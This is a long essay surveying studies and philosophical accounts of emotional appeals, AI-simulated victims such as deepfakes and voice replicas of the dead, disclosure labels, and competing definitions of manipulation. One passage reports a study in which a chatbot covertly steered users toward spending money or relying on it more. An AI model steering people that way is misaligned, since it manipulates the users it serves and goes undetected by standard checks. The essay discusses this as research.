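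None of these experiments tests a victim's story under the conditions most likely to make it persuasive. A chatbot has no loss of its own to describe, so under the storytelling instruction it could only pass on other people's experiences or invent some, and participants knew that they were reading text from a survey. When a bereaved mother asks an assistant to help word her speech, the speech has force because she lived through the loss. The assistant could therefore improve it even if AI-written stories persuade no better than AI-written arguments.

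An appeal's power also can't be judged by how manipulative it looks. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice, and in some conversations the chatbot secretly steered them, for instance towards spending money or relying on it more. The researchers scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation, and the scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. These were private conversations about matters such as investing and loneliness, so the result may not apply to political speeches. But an assistant that screened requests for manipulative language could easily stop clumsy messages and let effective ones through.

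### From opinions to signatures

Campaigns often care more about what people do than what they think, and emotional appeals compare better when the measure is action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to talk to an AI about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

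The second of their two experiments compared eight strategies. One stirred up emotion, another supplied information about the issue, and others used techniques such as getting people to plan when and how they would act. Across all eight, people who had a persuasive conversation were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign the petition than those who had a neutral one. Information was among the best strategies for changing attitudes towards the petition but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies came first at 23.7. The emotional strategy ranked between information and the third-placed strategy, which scored 20.6, so it beat information by at most about four points.

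That result only weakly favours emotion, since every strategy worked and the differences were small. Success at changing attitudes also did not predict success at getting signatures. Attitudes moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who already had. The AI was getting sympathisers to act on a view they already held. This is consistent with Zebregs and colleagues' finding that stories do better at changing intentions than attitudes.

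Most visitors who sent Shotline calls presumably already supported the campaign. The voices may have mobilised these supporters more than they persuaded the lawmakers who received the calls.

People can also sign a petition to end an awkward conversation. Social pressure probably explains little of the effect here, though, because the participants were paid and could leave the petition page at any point without reproach. It might explain much more outside an experiment, if a victim's father were collecting signatures in person.

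### The missing audience

Almost all of this research measures what people think or do when nobody is watching. Small and colleagues designed their experiments so that donors would feel no pressure from the experimenter. Participants in the chatbot studies answered survey questions on a screen. Petition signers gave their names to an organisation's website, but no bereaved family saw who had declined to sign. Kubin and her colleagues studied some face-to-face conversations, but they recorded respect, not the objections people kept to themselves.

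These studies measured private answers, which are the right measure for predicting a secret ballot. But a speech that silenced a whole hearing without changing anyone's opinion would have counted as a failure in each of them. To detect the silencing, researchers would have to ask people for their views twice, once anonymously and once in a reply that the victim's family would read, and compare the answers. They would also need to test a message that makes the same claim without a victim, since some people keep quiet about politics whoever is speaking.

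## What changes when the victim is simulated?

On the evidence so far, simulating a victim weakens a message at least as often as it strengthens it. Someone else also chooses the simulated victim's words, and a campaign can use simulation to present a victim who never existed. The choice of words matters most for an AI assistant, which often drafts them.

### How audiences react

Hang Lu of the University of Michigan and Haoran Chu of the University of Florida ran the experiment closest to the Shotline, published in August 2023 according to the University of Florida's *Chris Chu Co-Authors Research Papers on Deepfake Narratives*. Participants watched deepfakes (AI-made videos of people saying or doing things they never did) in which people who had supposedly died because of drunk driving or domestic violence told their stories. WTF Fun Fact's *New Deepfake Research*, a popular summary, puts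 the sample at about 2,000.

*Deepfakes for Good* (Kumar, 2023), an account of a talk by Lu, reports that the videos lowered support for policy changes on both issues. Participants who found the video realistic, identified with the victim, or felt compassion or surprise were more supportive. Those who thought it desecrated the dead were neither more nor less supportive, so distaste doesn't seem to explain the drop. The popular summary attributes the drop to a general distrust of deepfakes. That is plausible, but *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025), a review of 22 deepfake studies, does not list trust among the things Lu and Chu measured.

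The same review lists no comparison in this experiment with another format, such as text or ordinary video. An actor telling the same story might have done just as badly. Lu and Chu also made their videos with Preface, a mobile app, and AI video has improved a lot since then. If realism increases support, a replica made in 2026 could do better than theirs.

More recent evidence on realism is discouraging for campaigners. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,580 participants. Highly realistic images made people more emotional, but they also provoked reactance and reduced trust in the source of the message. Support for climate action did not rise. The negative effects were strongest when people suspected that AI had made a highly realistic image, or knew it from a label. The images showed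 disasters rather than a person asking for a law, but a lifelike replica of a victim could provoke the same mixture of emotion and resistance.

Deepfakes may change what people believe about a person or a fact more easily than what they want from government. In *Fighting fake news with fake faces*, Lu showed 1,346 people videos in which a source of misinformation appeared to retract its claims. The videos corrected false beliefs but did not change support for policies. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which fake videos of politicians damaged their reputations without shifting viewers' wider political beliefs. A replica of a shooting victim might likewise make people think warmly of the victim but not change their views on rifles.

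In 2021 an Israeli campaign called Listen to My Voice released deepfakes in which women murdered by their partners appeared to describe the abuse that came before. *The Ethical Implications of Prosocial Synthetic Resuscitation* (2025) analysed viewers' comments and found that most supported this use of deepfakes because they thought the cause was important and the message powerful. Some of the commenters had misunderstood how the technology worked. People can also praise a campaign without changing their minds. Commenters are not a cross-section of viewers either, and someone who found the videos ghoulish may have hesitated to say so under a video of a murdered woman.

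A much smaller study gives a better idea of what viewers feel. In *From Statistics to Individuals* (2026), participants explored a visualization in which avatars stood for victims of femicide, and many felt closer to the victims than they would have with a chart. One man said statistics left the victims "out of sight, out of mind". But two participants said they felt helpless, a poor result for campaigners who want people to act.

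### The same words as text

Someone who asks an assistant to write a replica's script could skip the replica and publish the script. Two experiments suggest that the text alone might work better. In *Resurrecting Historical Figures*, 813 people either watched a deepfake of Albert Einstein or Marie Curie telling their life story or read the same words. The readers were more absorbed in the story, and through that absorption the text also did better on credibility, identification with the speaker and willingness to share.

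In *Deepfaking the Past*, Soto-Sanfiel and Fu (2026) tested 332 Americans using the same two scientists, then retested the participants a week later. Both times, people remembered more of the written accounts than of the deepfakes and thought the written accounts were truer. Belief in both faded over the week, but faster for the deepfakes.

Both experiments compared deepfakes only with text, so the difference may have come from watching rather than reading, and an ordinary film with an actor might also have been less persuasive than text. The simulated Einstein also isn't asking for a law, and nobody has to face his parents. A deepfake of a dead boy may convince people less than a text written in his voice and still be harder to argue against in front of his father.

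The text versions were also simulations, since they were written in the first person as a dead scientist. The synthetic face and voice were less persuasive than the text. An assistant that refused to make video of a dead person but wrote the monologue might therefore be refusing the less persuasive part of the job.

### What a label does

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested whether people disregard a video once they know it is fake. In two of its three experiments, Americans watched what looked like secret footage of a local official in a bar admitting he had taken a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Both characters were fictional. Some participants saw a deepfake, and others saw a real video of an actor performing the same script.

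Before watching the video, some participants read a specific warning that it was a deepfake. This warning was false for those who then saw the real video. In the second experiment, others read only a general warning that deepfakes exist. The researchers then asked participants whether the person was guilty and why. The table gives the percentage who said the person was guilty and cited the video's content.

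| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake (second experiment) | 86.5 | 62.5 | 47.1 |
| Official, real | 89.7 | 82.1 | 65.8 |
| Influencer, deepfake (third experiment) | 87.5 | – | 56.0 |
| Influencer, real | 83.3 | – | 78.9 |

When noise from a slot machine drowned out the official's confession, only 10.4 percent gave that answer. So the specific warning removed roughly half of the deepfake's influence in the bribery case and less in the other. The deepfake kept some of its influence partly because some people didn't believe the warning. But in the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who saw the deepfake after a specific warning and agreed that it was fake still relied on it to judge the official guilty.

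These numbers may exaggerate the problem. The official was invented for the experiment, so participants may have treated his confession as part of the story they had to judge, much as they would a confession in a film. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge this possibility.

A labelled replica of a real victim also differs from a fake confession because much of what it recounts may be true. Uzi Garcia really was shot, so a lawmaker who hears his synthetic voice should discount only the suggestion that he himself wants something from Congress. The label "voice made with AI" doesn't help her much with that, because it leaves out who chose the words. "Written by his family" would be more useful, but no experiment here tested that kind of label.

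Bünzli and Eppler found that realistic images with an AI label provoked resistance, so campaigners have some reason to worry that a label will ruin the effect. But people became less willing to make personal sacrifices for the climate when they suspected that AI had made an image and nobody had told them. Kumar also describes an experiment by Lu and a colleague on deepfake parodies, in which a disclaimer seemed to help policy support. A campaign is probably better off disclosing its use of AI if its audience is likely to guess.

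Labels can harm living victims too. The false warning reduced belief in the official's real confession by more than 20 percentage points. An opponent could try to discredit a mother's genuine video by calling it a deepfake.

### Who chooses the words?

Chris Pelkey died in a road-rage shooting in Arizona in 2021, and in 2025 his family played an AI video of him at his killer's sentencing. *Why a US court allowed a dead man to deliver his own* (Metzger and Kirchengast, 2025) reports that the family had struggled to get a victim impact statement right and decided to have Pelkey "speak" for himself. His sister, Stacey Wales, had been thinking about her own statement since the first trial in 2023, according to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025).

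Wales wrote the script, in which her brother, Pelkey, tells the man who shot him that they could probably have been friends in another life and that he believes in forgiveness. Wales has said that these were not necessarily her own feelings. That is evidence of her honesty, because a sister who only wanted to express her own feelings through him would have written something angrier. The Irish Times' *The victim delivered a searing impact statement. Just one thing felt off* (2025) accepts that the family meant well but still finds the result troubling. Wales may have guessed exactly what her brother would have said, but he can't confirm it.

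A living witness who dislikes a line can refuse to read it. Ronald Hayes, the bereaved father in the North Carolina attack ad, lost control of how a political committee used him, but he could at least tell a reporter so. A survivor who campaigns for longer prison sentences at 20 may also campaign against them at 40, whereas a replica expresses whatever opinion its operators give it.

Making the replica interactive doesn't solve this. Joaquin Oliver's avatar could respond to Jim Acosta's questions, but an AI model produced the answers. A skilled questioner who exposed a contradiction in them would learn something about the model, whereas the same contradiction from a human witness might show that the witness had misremembered or was hiding something.

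In *Artificially Alive*, Divon and Pentzold examined 50 AI resurrections from the United States, Europe, the Near East and East Asia. One of the three main types they found uses victims of violence in politics or commemoration, often as posthumous witnesses. They call this use of the dead "spectral labor" because the dead involuntarily supply the data, the likeness and the emotion. AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, also titled *Artificially Alive*, raises the case of Charlie Kirk, the American conservative activist whom a gunman killed in 2025. A replica could keep spreading his views to new audiences, though he could not refuse and nobody would be accountable for what it said.

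If the family publicly backs the replica, someone is accountable for what it says. Reporters can ask Manuel Oliver why his son's avatar speaks in favour of a particular law, but then they are questioning a grieving father, which people already find so hard to do.

### Who may speak for the dead?

Close relatives have the best claim to speak for the victim because they usually lost the most and knew him best, including which jokes he made and whom he forgave. It would also be odd to let a newspaper speculate about what a murdered boy would have wanted but forbid his mother to do so.

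Grief changes what relatives remember. In *The Dead Have Never Been This Talkative*, Pillay quotes the memory researcher Elizabeth Loftus on a grandfather who used to yell at his wife and became "the most wonderful man in the world" after he died. A family can therefore write a script that is sincere but misrepresents the person who died. Relatives who run a political campaign have a further reason to remember their son as agreeing with it.

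The dead person's wishes would be better evidence than anyone's memory, but *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) notes that most people who have died never explicitly agreed to a replica. Few of the young people in the Shotline calls had probably thought about it. Even someone who agreed to have his voice replicated might object to a particular bill it was used to support.

It therefore matters how much a replica invents. One that reads aloud from a dead girl's diary invents only the sound, while one that gives her view of a law drafted five years after her death also invents the opinion, even if every fact in its script is true. Religion Unplugged's *Making AI Dead Facsimiles Raises Ethical Quandaries* asks whether having the dead comment on events long after their deaths diminishes their reputations. It cites the funeral oration of the Athenian statesman Pericles, who held that the living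 can hardly equal the standing of the dead. Part of that standing comes from the fact that the living can't reach them, so a campaign that relies on it too often may weaken it.

Philosophers have long disputed whether the dead can be wronged. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because when it comes we no longer exist. On that view, a false replica of a dead person cannot harm them. In the 1980s, George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg replied that people have interests that outlast them. If someone spent her life building a reputation for honesty, a lie told about her after her death damages something she cared about while alive.

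If Feinberg and Pitcher are right, their view can count in favor of replicas as well as against them. A teenager who cared about stopping shootings might have an interest in his name serving that cause. Some of the Israeli commenters reasoned this way, and *The Ethical Implications of Prosocial Synthetic Resuscitation* describes a tension in their comments between protecting the dead women's autonomy and using their likenesses for a good purpose. If Epicurus is right, the living still matter, including listeners who may believe that the victim held the view the replica expresses.

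Outsiders have a much weaker claim than relatives to simulate a dead person. *Digital desecrations* (Mantzarlis, 2026) describes deepfakes that mock people who died tragically, including Renée Good, whom a US immigration officer shot dead in Minneapolis in January 2026. Requiring the family's permission would rule out these videos and allow the Shotline, but it would not settle cases where relatives disagree.

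Suppose a girl dies in a school shooting and her mother wants a replica of her to ask for a ban on semi-automatic rifles, while her father thinks a ban would be useless. Both parents can testify, and a committee that hears them will learn that they disagree. But the replica can take only one side, so the parent who commissions it presents their own view as their daughter's. This seems a good reason to let either parent block a political replica, though neither should be able to block the other's speech.

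Victims' families can also disagree. Andrew Pollack, whose daughter Meadow died in the same shooting as Joaquin Oliver, campaigned for better school security and against new gun laws. The two families could use replicas of their children to lobby Congress for opposite policies with equal authority.

*Multi-stakeholder perspectives on governing innovation in the digital afterlife* found that most respondents wanted some form of governance but agreed little on which. It suggests considering a replica's purpose, protecting the dignity of the dead, and shielding vulnerable people who interact with the replica, such as children and mourners.

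Research on mourning suggests one practical compromise. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), a study with 16 participants, adopts Morris and Brubaker's distinction between "reincarnation", in which a system speaks as the dead person, and "representation", in which it speaks about them. In representation, "I love tulips" becomes "Jenny's favorite flower was the tulip." In a political speech, "I want you to pass this bill" would become "I think my son would have wanted this bill." The second sentence is still moving, and a listener can ask the parent why she thinks so.

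### Victims who never existed

When the victim is invented, there is no real person's memory to protect and no family to consult. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported on two AI avatars from the United Nations University Centre for Policy Research. Amina was a fictional woman who had fled Sudan and lived in a refugee camp in Chad, and Abdalla was a fictional soldier in the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war. Website visitors could ask them questions.

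Eduardo Albrecht, who led the project, told 404 Media that he and his students had been playing with an idea and were not proposing it to the UN. But the project's paper suggested that such avatars could eventually help make a case to donors quickly. It also reported that many people who tried them at a workshop reacted badly, with some pointing out that refugees can speak for themselves.

Aid campaigns have had a similar argument over pictures. In October 2025 the Guardian reported that charities and individuals were using AI images of hungry children and abused girls on social media. Arsenii Alenichev, a researcher at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, had collected more than 100. He objected that the images repeat visual clichés of poverty, such as cracked earth and children with empty plates. Image generators learn from existing pictures, so they tend to reproduce the stereotypes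 that many charities have tried for years to drop.

The makers have serious reasons for simulating victims. Plan International's Dutch branch used AI images in a 2023 campaign against child marriage, and said this protected the privacy and dignity of real girls. A girl whose photograph appears in such a campaign may have to live with it for decades, and a refugee who criticises an armed group may put relatives in danger. As Alenichev pointed out, synthetic pictures are also cheap and spare an organisation the trouble of getting consent.

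However, the critics' complaint that invented people displace real ones applies much more strongly when an organisation wants to save money than when it wants to protect a refugee. An organisation worried about her safety can interview her, change her name and have an actor or an avatar speak her words, so she still decides what to say, while one that wants to save money has no reason to talk to her at all.

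Some organisations have since pulled back from simulating victims. By 2025 Plan International had adopted guidance against using AI to depict individual children. The UN took down a video with AI re-enactments of sexual violence in war after the Guardian asked about it. The UN said that mixing real footage with nearly real artificial content could endanger the integrity of information.

Audiences may be wary of AI-written accounts of suffering, though less so when they are told that AI wrote them. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, people read personal stories and then rated how their empathy would change if AI had written all of them, from 1 (a lot less) to 4 (a lot more). The average rating was between 1.8 and 1.9 among people who did not know who had written the stories, and between 2.1 and 2.2 among those who knew they had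 read ChatGPT's work. People were predicting their own feelings and may have been too pessimistic, since a fiction label made little difference to Green and Brock's readers.

People used invented victims to promote causes long before AI. Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) turned many Americans against slavery with invented characters. When defenders of slavery accused her of exaggerating, she published a second book documenting the real cases behind the novel. A group that wants to use a victim's story labelled as fiction could also document the real cases behind it, and an assistant could ask which real cases the story is based on before writing it.

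AI makes it easier for a campaign to present a victim. A campaign used to need somebody who had suffered the harm, agreed with the proposed remedy and would say so in public. Such people were easier to find when the harm was real, so their testimony was evidence that it was. Suppose 100 campaigns each ask for a law, and 50 of them describe a real harm while the other 50 describe an imaginary one. Of the campaigns with a real harm, 40 find a willing victim. Of the others, five find someone who is lying or mistaken. A listener who sees a campaign with a victim can then be 40/45, or 89 percent, confident that the harm is real.

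Suppose each of the 55 campaigns without a victim invents one and presents it as real. All 100 campaigns now have a victim, so the listener's confidence falls to 50 percent, the same as if she had seen no victims at all. The campaigns with genuine victims lose as much credibility as the rest. If the 55 label their inventions honestly, an unlabelled victim still gives her 89 percent confidence. The proportions are made up, but they show why passing off an invented victim as real harms real victims, even when the law it supports is a good one.

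Labelling has a downside for honest groups in this example. Only ten of the 55 labelled campaigns describe a real harm, so a listener may take the label as a sign that the group couldn't find a real victim. A group whose witnesses are in danger should therefore say so and back up the story with evidence that people can check.

Real victims' cases also include awkward facts. The gun owner in Ethan Song's case had fitted locks, and AmmoLand's writer found that Jaycee Webster had dealt marijuana. Some of these facts are irrelevant and cruel to mention, but others, like the locks, bear directly on whether a proposed law would work. An invented case needn't include any awkward facts. A consultant can ask an assistant for 50 versions of a dead child's story, test them on voters and keep the one that leaves opponents with nothing to say.

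For now, a simulated victim who is labelled as invented is easier to oppose than a real one, because a politician can say that Amina does not exist without insulting a real person. Her makers can reply that she represents thousands of real women. That may make the politician hesitate, but he can ask to hear from one of those women.

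## When does emotional pressure count as manipulation?

Representative Tim Burchett called the Shotline's calls "fraudulent", although the messages disclosed the AI voices and the deaths were real. "Manipulative" would have been a better complaint, but it is harder to define. Philosophers' definitions differ on whether a message that is open, sincere and painful to refuse is manipulative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and has run out of arguments. He could try to make her feel guilty about her preference or convince her that her friends will scorn her for it. Most people would call both tactics manipulative. A victim's appeal can make some listeners feel guilty and others merely expect scorn. But according to the entry, making Tonya feel guilty may not be manipulation at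 all if her plan is seriously immoral.

### Room for judgement

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives one of the broadest definitions in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015). He calls an attempt to influence people manipulative to the degree that it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to their capacity for reflection and deliberation". One of his examples is a father who wants his adult child to visit him in a remote Nebraska town. The father points out that raising the child was not always fun and that he may not live much longer. He hides nothing, and everything he says may be true.

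Sunstein concedes that without the word "sufficiently", the definition would cover a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice, or a politician who argues for same-sex marriage by describing the lives of same-sex couples. The word makes manipulation a matter of degree. A mother who explains which clause of a bill would have helped her son, and then takes questions, gives her listeners plenty of opportunity to think. Joaquin Oliver's message, which includes the question of how many dead voices it will take before the listener finally listens, gives them much less.

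Sunstein also argues that a tactic can be manipulative even when it is disclosed. If a cinema announced that its previews contained subliminal advertisements, the audience could still object to them. By the same reasoning, a campaign's replica can still be manipulative even if the campaign labels it as a replica.

Barnhill (2016) questioned whether deliberation is the right thing to focus on. Sunstein's article had already credited her with raising the problem that some responses, such as immediate attraction to a person, are properly automatic, yet other people may still be able to manipulate those responses. Grief for a dead child also seems properly automatic. Nobody ought to deliberate before feeling it, so if a campaign that stirs it up makes listeners skip a step they should have taken, that step comes later, between feeling the grief and supporting the bill.

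Sunstein has since changed his wording. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he defines manipulation as a form of trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice. He illustrates this by telling the interviewer that he spent 15 years on his book, has two children and two dogs, and doesn't know how he will cope if people dislike the book. The example fits awkwardly with the word "trickery", because an interviewer who took the plea seriously would have felt pressure to praise the book without being tricked.

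### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. This explains why people often feel used when they discover that someone has manipulated them. On this definition, passing off an invented victim as real is manipulation, but playing an openly labelled replica seems not to be.

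Guilt trips, peer pressure and nagging are the usual counterexamples to the view that manipulation requires concealment. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim, yet many people would call it manipulation. Some philosophers therefore argue that the concealment lies in the manipulator's intention. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. His version might cover the engineered campaign, since voters hear true stories from real people without knowing that a consultant chose those people because nobody could decently reply to them. But concealment can't be the only thing wrong with that campaign, because opponents would still have to contradict a grieving family even if the consultant published the plan.

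A defender of the hidden-influence view could say that labeling a video as fake doesn't show viewers how much it influences them. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, some people who agreed that a video was fake still relied on it, and they may not have noticed how much it was affecting them. That may be right, but by that standard almost any moving speech would count as hidden influence, because few people can say how much a speaker's tone of voice has swayed them.

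### Guilt that does not fit the facts

In a 1996 paper, the philosopher Robert Noggle treated manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. False beliefs fall short, and so do emotions that don't suit the situation. Manipulators also direct people's attention to things that matter less to the choice they face. On this view, a guilt trip is manipulative because the guilt is undeserved or excessive.

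An approach that counts causing unsuitable emotions as manipulation can explain cases that contain no lie. The "Daisy" advertisement from Lyndon Johnson's 1964 presidential campaign shows a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion. People often cite it as a classic case of political manipulation, but Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, finds it hard to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. Under this approach, the ad was manipulative if it made viewers more afraid of Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, than they had good reason to be.

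Joaquin's message to lawmakers is that their inaction "creates more voices". Some guilt is fitting if Congress could have passed a law that would have saved lives. Otherwise, lawmakers would be feeling guilty about deaths they could not have prevented. So nobody can decide whether the message is manipulative without first settling much of the argument about gun control. Supporters of such a law will tend to find the guilt deserved and opponents will tend to find it manipulative, which makes this definition hard for a politically neutral assistant to apply.

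Philosophers also disagree about whose standards count. Noggle, in 1996, and Claudia Mills hold that manipulators must regard the feeling or reason as faulty. Others, including Jason Hanna, ask whether it actually is faulty. Manuel Oliver clearly believes that lawmakers share the blame for deaths like his son's, so on the first view he isn't manipulating anyone, even if he is wrong about the law. On the same view, a consultant who sent out his script while thinking the law useless would be manipulating everyone who heard it.

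The main counterexamples to this account are again peer pressure and nagging, which can work without giving anyone a false belief or an unsuitable feeling. For example, a lawmaker who expects voters to think her cruel for objecting may be right.

### Does the feeling bear on the claim?

Logic textbooks have long listed the appeal to pity, or *argumentum ad misericordiam*, as a fallacy. The standard example is a student who asks for a higher mark because he has had a hard year. Suspicion of such appeals goes back at least to Plato's account of Socrates' trial, in which Socrates tells the jury that he has three sons but will not bring them into court to win its sympathy.

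Walton objects to treating all such appeals as fallacies because pity is sometimes relevant. It is a good reason to donate to famine relief but a poor reason to believe that a student understands chemistry. In 1995 he published a case study of a Kuwaiti girl's testimony about babies taken from incubators. Pity was the right response if her story was true, but it could not show that the story was true, and it made people reluctant to ask whether it was.

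Emotions can also help people see what is at stake. Someone who hears about Uzi Garcia's death and feels nothing has missed something about gun violence. In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan argues that anger at an injustice can be apt even when it does the angry person no good. A bereaved father's anger may lose his cause votes in Congress and still be an accurate response to what happened.

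Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson (2000) use the term "moralistic fallacy" for inferring that an emotion doesn't fit its object because it would be wrong to feel it. For example, it may be wrong to laugh at a cruel joke, but that doesn't show the joke isn't funny. People can make a similar mistake about objections to socially unrebuttable messages. "That law would not have saved your son" is a cruel thing to say to a mother, and listeners may conclude from its cruelty that it is false.

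A useful test is therefore to ask whether the feeling bears on the claim. Suppose a mother whose son died playing with an unlocked gun asks for a law requiring owners to lock up guns in homes with children. Suppose also that 40 children a year die this way in her state. The benefit of the law can be written as

B = 40 × r × w

where r is the share of these deaths that the law would prevent and w is the weight that a listener gives to each death.

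Her grief can properly change w, the weight listeners give to each death. If they had thought of such deaths as a statistic, they may realise that they had been taking them too lightly. But her grief is no evidence about r, the share of deaths the law would prevent, which depends on how many owners would obey the law and whether anybody would enforce it. If r is 10 percent, the law saves four children a year, and a listener who doubles w should value the law twice as much. If r is zero, the law has no benefit, whatever the value of w.

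The facts in the mother's story may bear on r even though her grief does not. In Ethan Song's case, for instance, the key was left in the box, which suggests that a law requiring only locks might not have helped. A listener could learn about the key from a police report. The law may also do harm, perhaps including the death of someone who could not reach a gun in time. That death should count as much as the others, even if no relative of that victim comes to the hearing.

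The same test applies to the other side. If a woman describes fighting off an intruder, her fear is relevant to how much self-defence matters, but not to whether this law would stop her from having her pistol.

A feeling can pass the test and still mislead listeners. For example, one vivid death may lead them to think that school shootings account for most gun deaths. The test also covers only what listeners should believe. A lawmaker may give the mother's grief its full weight, conclude that r is close to zero, and still have to tell her so in public.

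### Raising the cost of refusal

An account of manipulation as pressure comes closest to describing that lawmaker's situation. In 1986 Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is unconvinced but takes the drug to keep the doctor happy. They placed such cases between persuasion and coercion and called them manipulation. The patient knows what the doctor wants and has no false beliefs about the drug, but finds it awkward to refuse.

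Marcia Baron (2003) describes manipulativeness as a vice, a tendency to go too far in trying to steer other people. The opposite vice is failing to step in when one should, for instance when a drunk guest is about to drive home. Her approach leaves room for a parent whose child was killed with an unlocked gun to press hard for a law, since staying silent might be wrong. How the parent presses also matters. A parent who makes one painful speech and then answers questions has probably not gone too far, but one who follows a wavering lawmaker around playing a recording of the dead child's voice may have.

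Much pressure is acceptable, so pressure alone shouldn't count as manipulation. Constituents who promise to vote a senator out make it harder for the senator to refuse them, and striking workers do the same to their employer. Under Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition, pressure is therefore manipulative only if it plays on a supposed weakness in the target. But a decent lawmaker stays quiet because she is reluctant to hurt a bereaved family, which is hardly a weakness. If that reluctance does count as one, decent people are easier to manipulate than callous ones. That may well be true, since AmmoLand's writer showed no such reluctance.

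In 2025, Noggle proposed another way to narrow the account. He now defines manipulation as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake, which in cases of pressure he takes to be acting against one's own better judgement. A lawmaker who believes she should vote against a bill but votes for it because she can't face the parents has made that mistake. Another lawmaker keeps quiet because she decides that her objection is too minor to be worth the damage to her reputation. If she is right, then on Noggle's account nobody has manipulated her. This seems too lenient towards a campaign that deliberately created the situation. Shlomo Cohen, another philosopher of manipulation, also doubts that manipulative pressure works through weakness of will.

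### Not caring why it works

Michael Klenk focuses on the attitude of the person doing the influencing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his account, a manipulator disregards whether their method shows the audience any reason to do what the manipulator wants. Someone can manipulate without intending to mislead anyone, if they don't care whether they do.

Moti Gorin raised a puzzle about manipulators who use good reasons. Suppose a consultant tests 50 messages on voters and finds that an accurate statistic works best. The voters who hear it learn something true and reason properly from it, but the consultant would have used a false figure if it had worked better. Gorin argues that manipulators deliberately fail to track reasons, and that they can do this without damaging anyone's ability to reason.

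By Klenk's account, sincere parents are usually not manipulative, because they want people to understand why the law matters to them. The account may be too lenient on a zealot who hounds a lawmaker for months in the honest belief that enough guilt will make her see the truth. It can also be too strict. Nobody minds when someone wears a good suit to a job interview, though he probably gives no thought to whether the suit shows the employer a reason to hire him.

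This account handles unintended effects well. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, though Joan is not conscious of wanting that. A grieving father might likewise silence a room without meaning to. If he notices and doesn't care whether anyone was convinced, it becomes harder to call him innocent.

### The five requests compared

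The table applies the five accounts to the test requests.

| Request | Too little room for judgement | Hidden influence | Faulty belief or feeling | Pressure | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parent's speech | Rarely | No | Only if it asks for undeserved guilt | Some, often unintended | No, if the parent wants people to understand |
| The labelled replica | Depends on the script | No | Yes, if listeners take the parent's opinion for the child's | Yes | Usually no |
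| The labelled invention | Depends on the story | No | Yes, if the case is untypical and listeners can't tell | Little | Depends on the group |
| The passed-off victim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until someone exposes it | Yes |
| The engineered campaign | Yes | The plan is hidden, but the stories are not | Yes, about the opponents | Yes | Yes |

Only presenting a fake victim as real is clearly manipulative on every account. The accounts disagree most about a labelled replica of a dead child's voice. If manipulation has to be hidden, the label makes the replica acceptable, but it does little to relieve the pressure on a lawmaker who has to respond. Neither account is satisfactory alone, because the hidden-influence account leaves out that pressure, which is what lawmakers would complain about, and counting all emotional pressure as manipulation would also condemn many parents who speak for themselves.

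Even a listener who knows the replica's voice is synthetic may come away with the faulty belief that the child held this view of the bill. A script that spoke about the child instead of as the child would largely fix that, but it would do less to reduce the pressure, since the mother may still be standing there.

The consultant behind the engineered campaign wants voters to conclude that anyone who answers it is heartless. This will be untrue of many opponents, so the campaign can lead voters to a false belief even if they believe nothing false about any victim. A consultant who sincerely shares that belief would not be manipulating voters under Noggle's 1996 definition, but could be under a definition that depends on whether the belief is actually false.

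Barnhill has suggested that applied ethics often doesn't need an agreed definition of manipulation. It can be more useful to identify the feature of a message that makes people call it manipulative, and then ask whether that feature is a problem. This seems the better approach for an assistant too, because a specific objection such as "listeners will think the child said this" identifies something to correct in a draft, which the label "manipulative" doesn't.

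Even a clearly manipulative message may be justified. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Irving is an FBI interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Baron holds that manipulation is presumptively wrong, but that circumstances can sometimes remove or outweigh that presumption. Patricia Greenspan notes that people have often recommended manipulation to those who can't get what they want openly, especially women. Bereaved parents facing Congress have little other power, so they have some claim to that excuse, and a much stronger one than a well-funded consultant has.

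### The listener and the opponent

Two people can have different complaints about the same message. Noggle illustrates this with a story from Rudinow. A man named Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith climbs a water tower and makes a scene. The police talk him down, believe that he is a danger to himself, and bring him back to the clinic. Smith has changed what the police believe, which Noggle calls psychological manipulation. He has not fooled the admitting officer, but he has changed the situation so that the officer now has to admit him, which Noggle calls situational manipulation.

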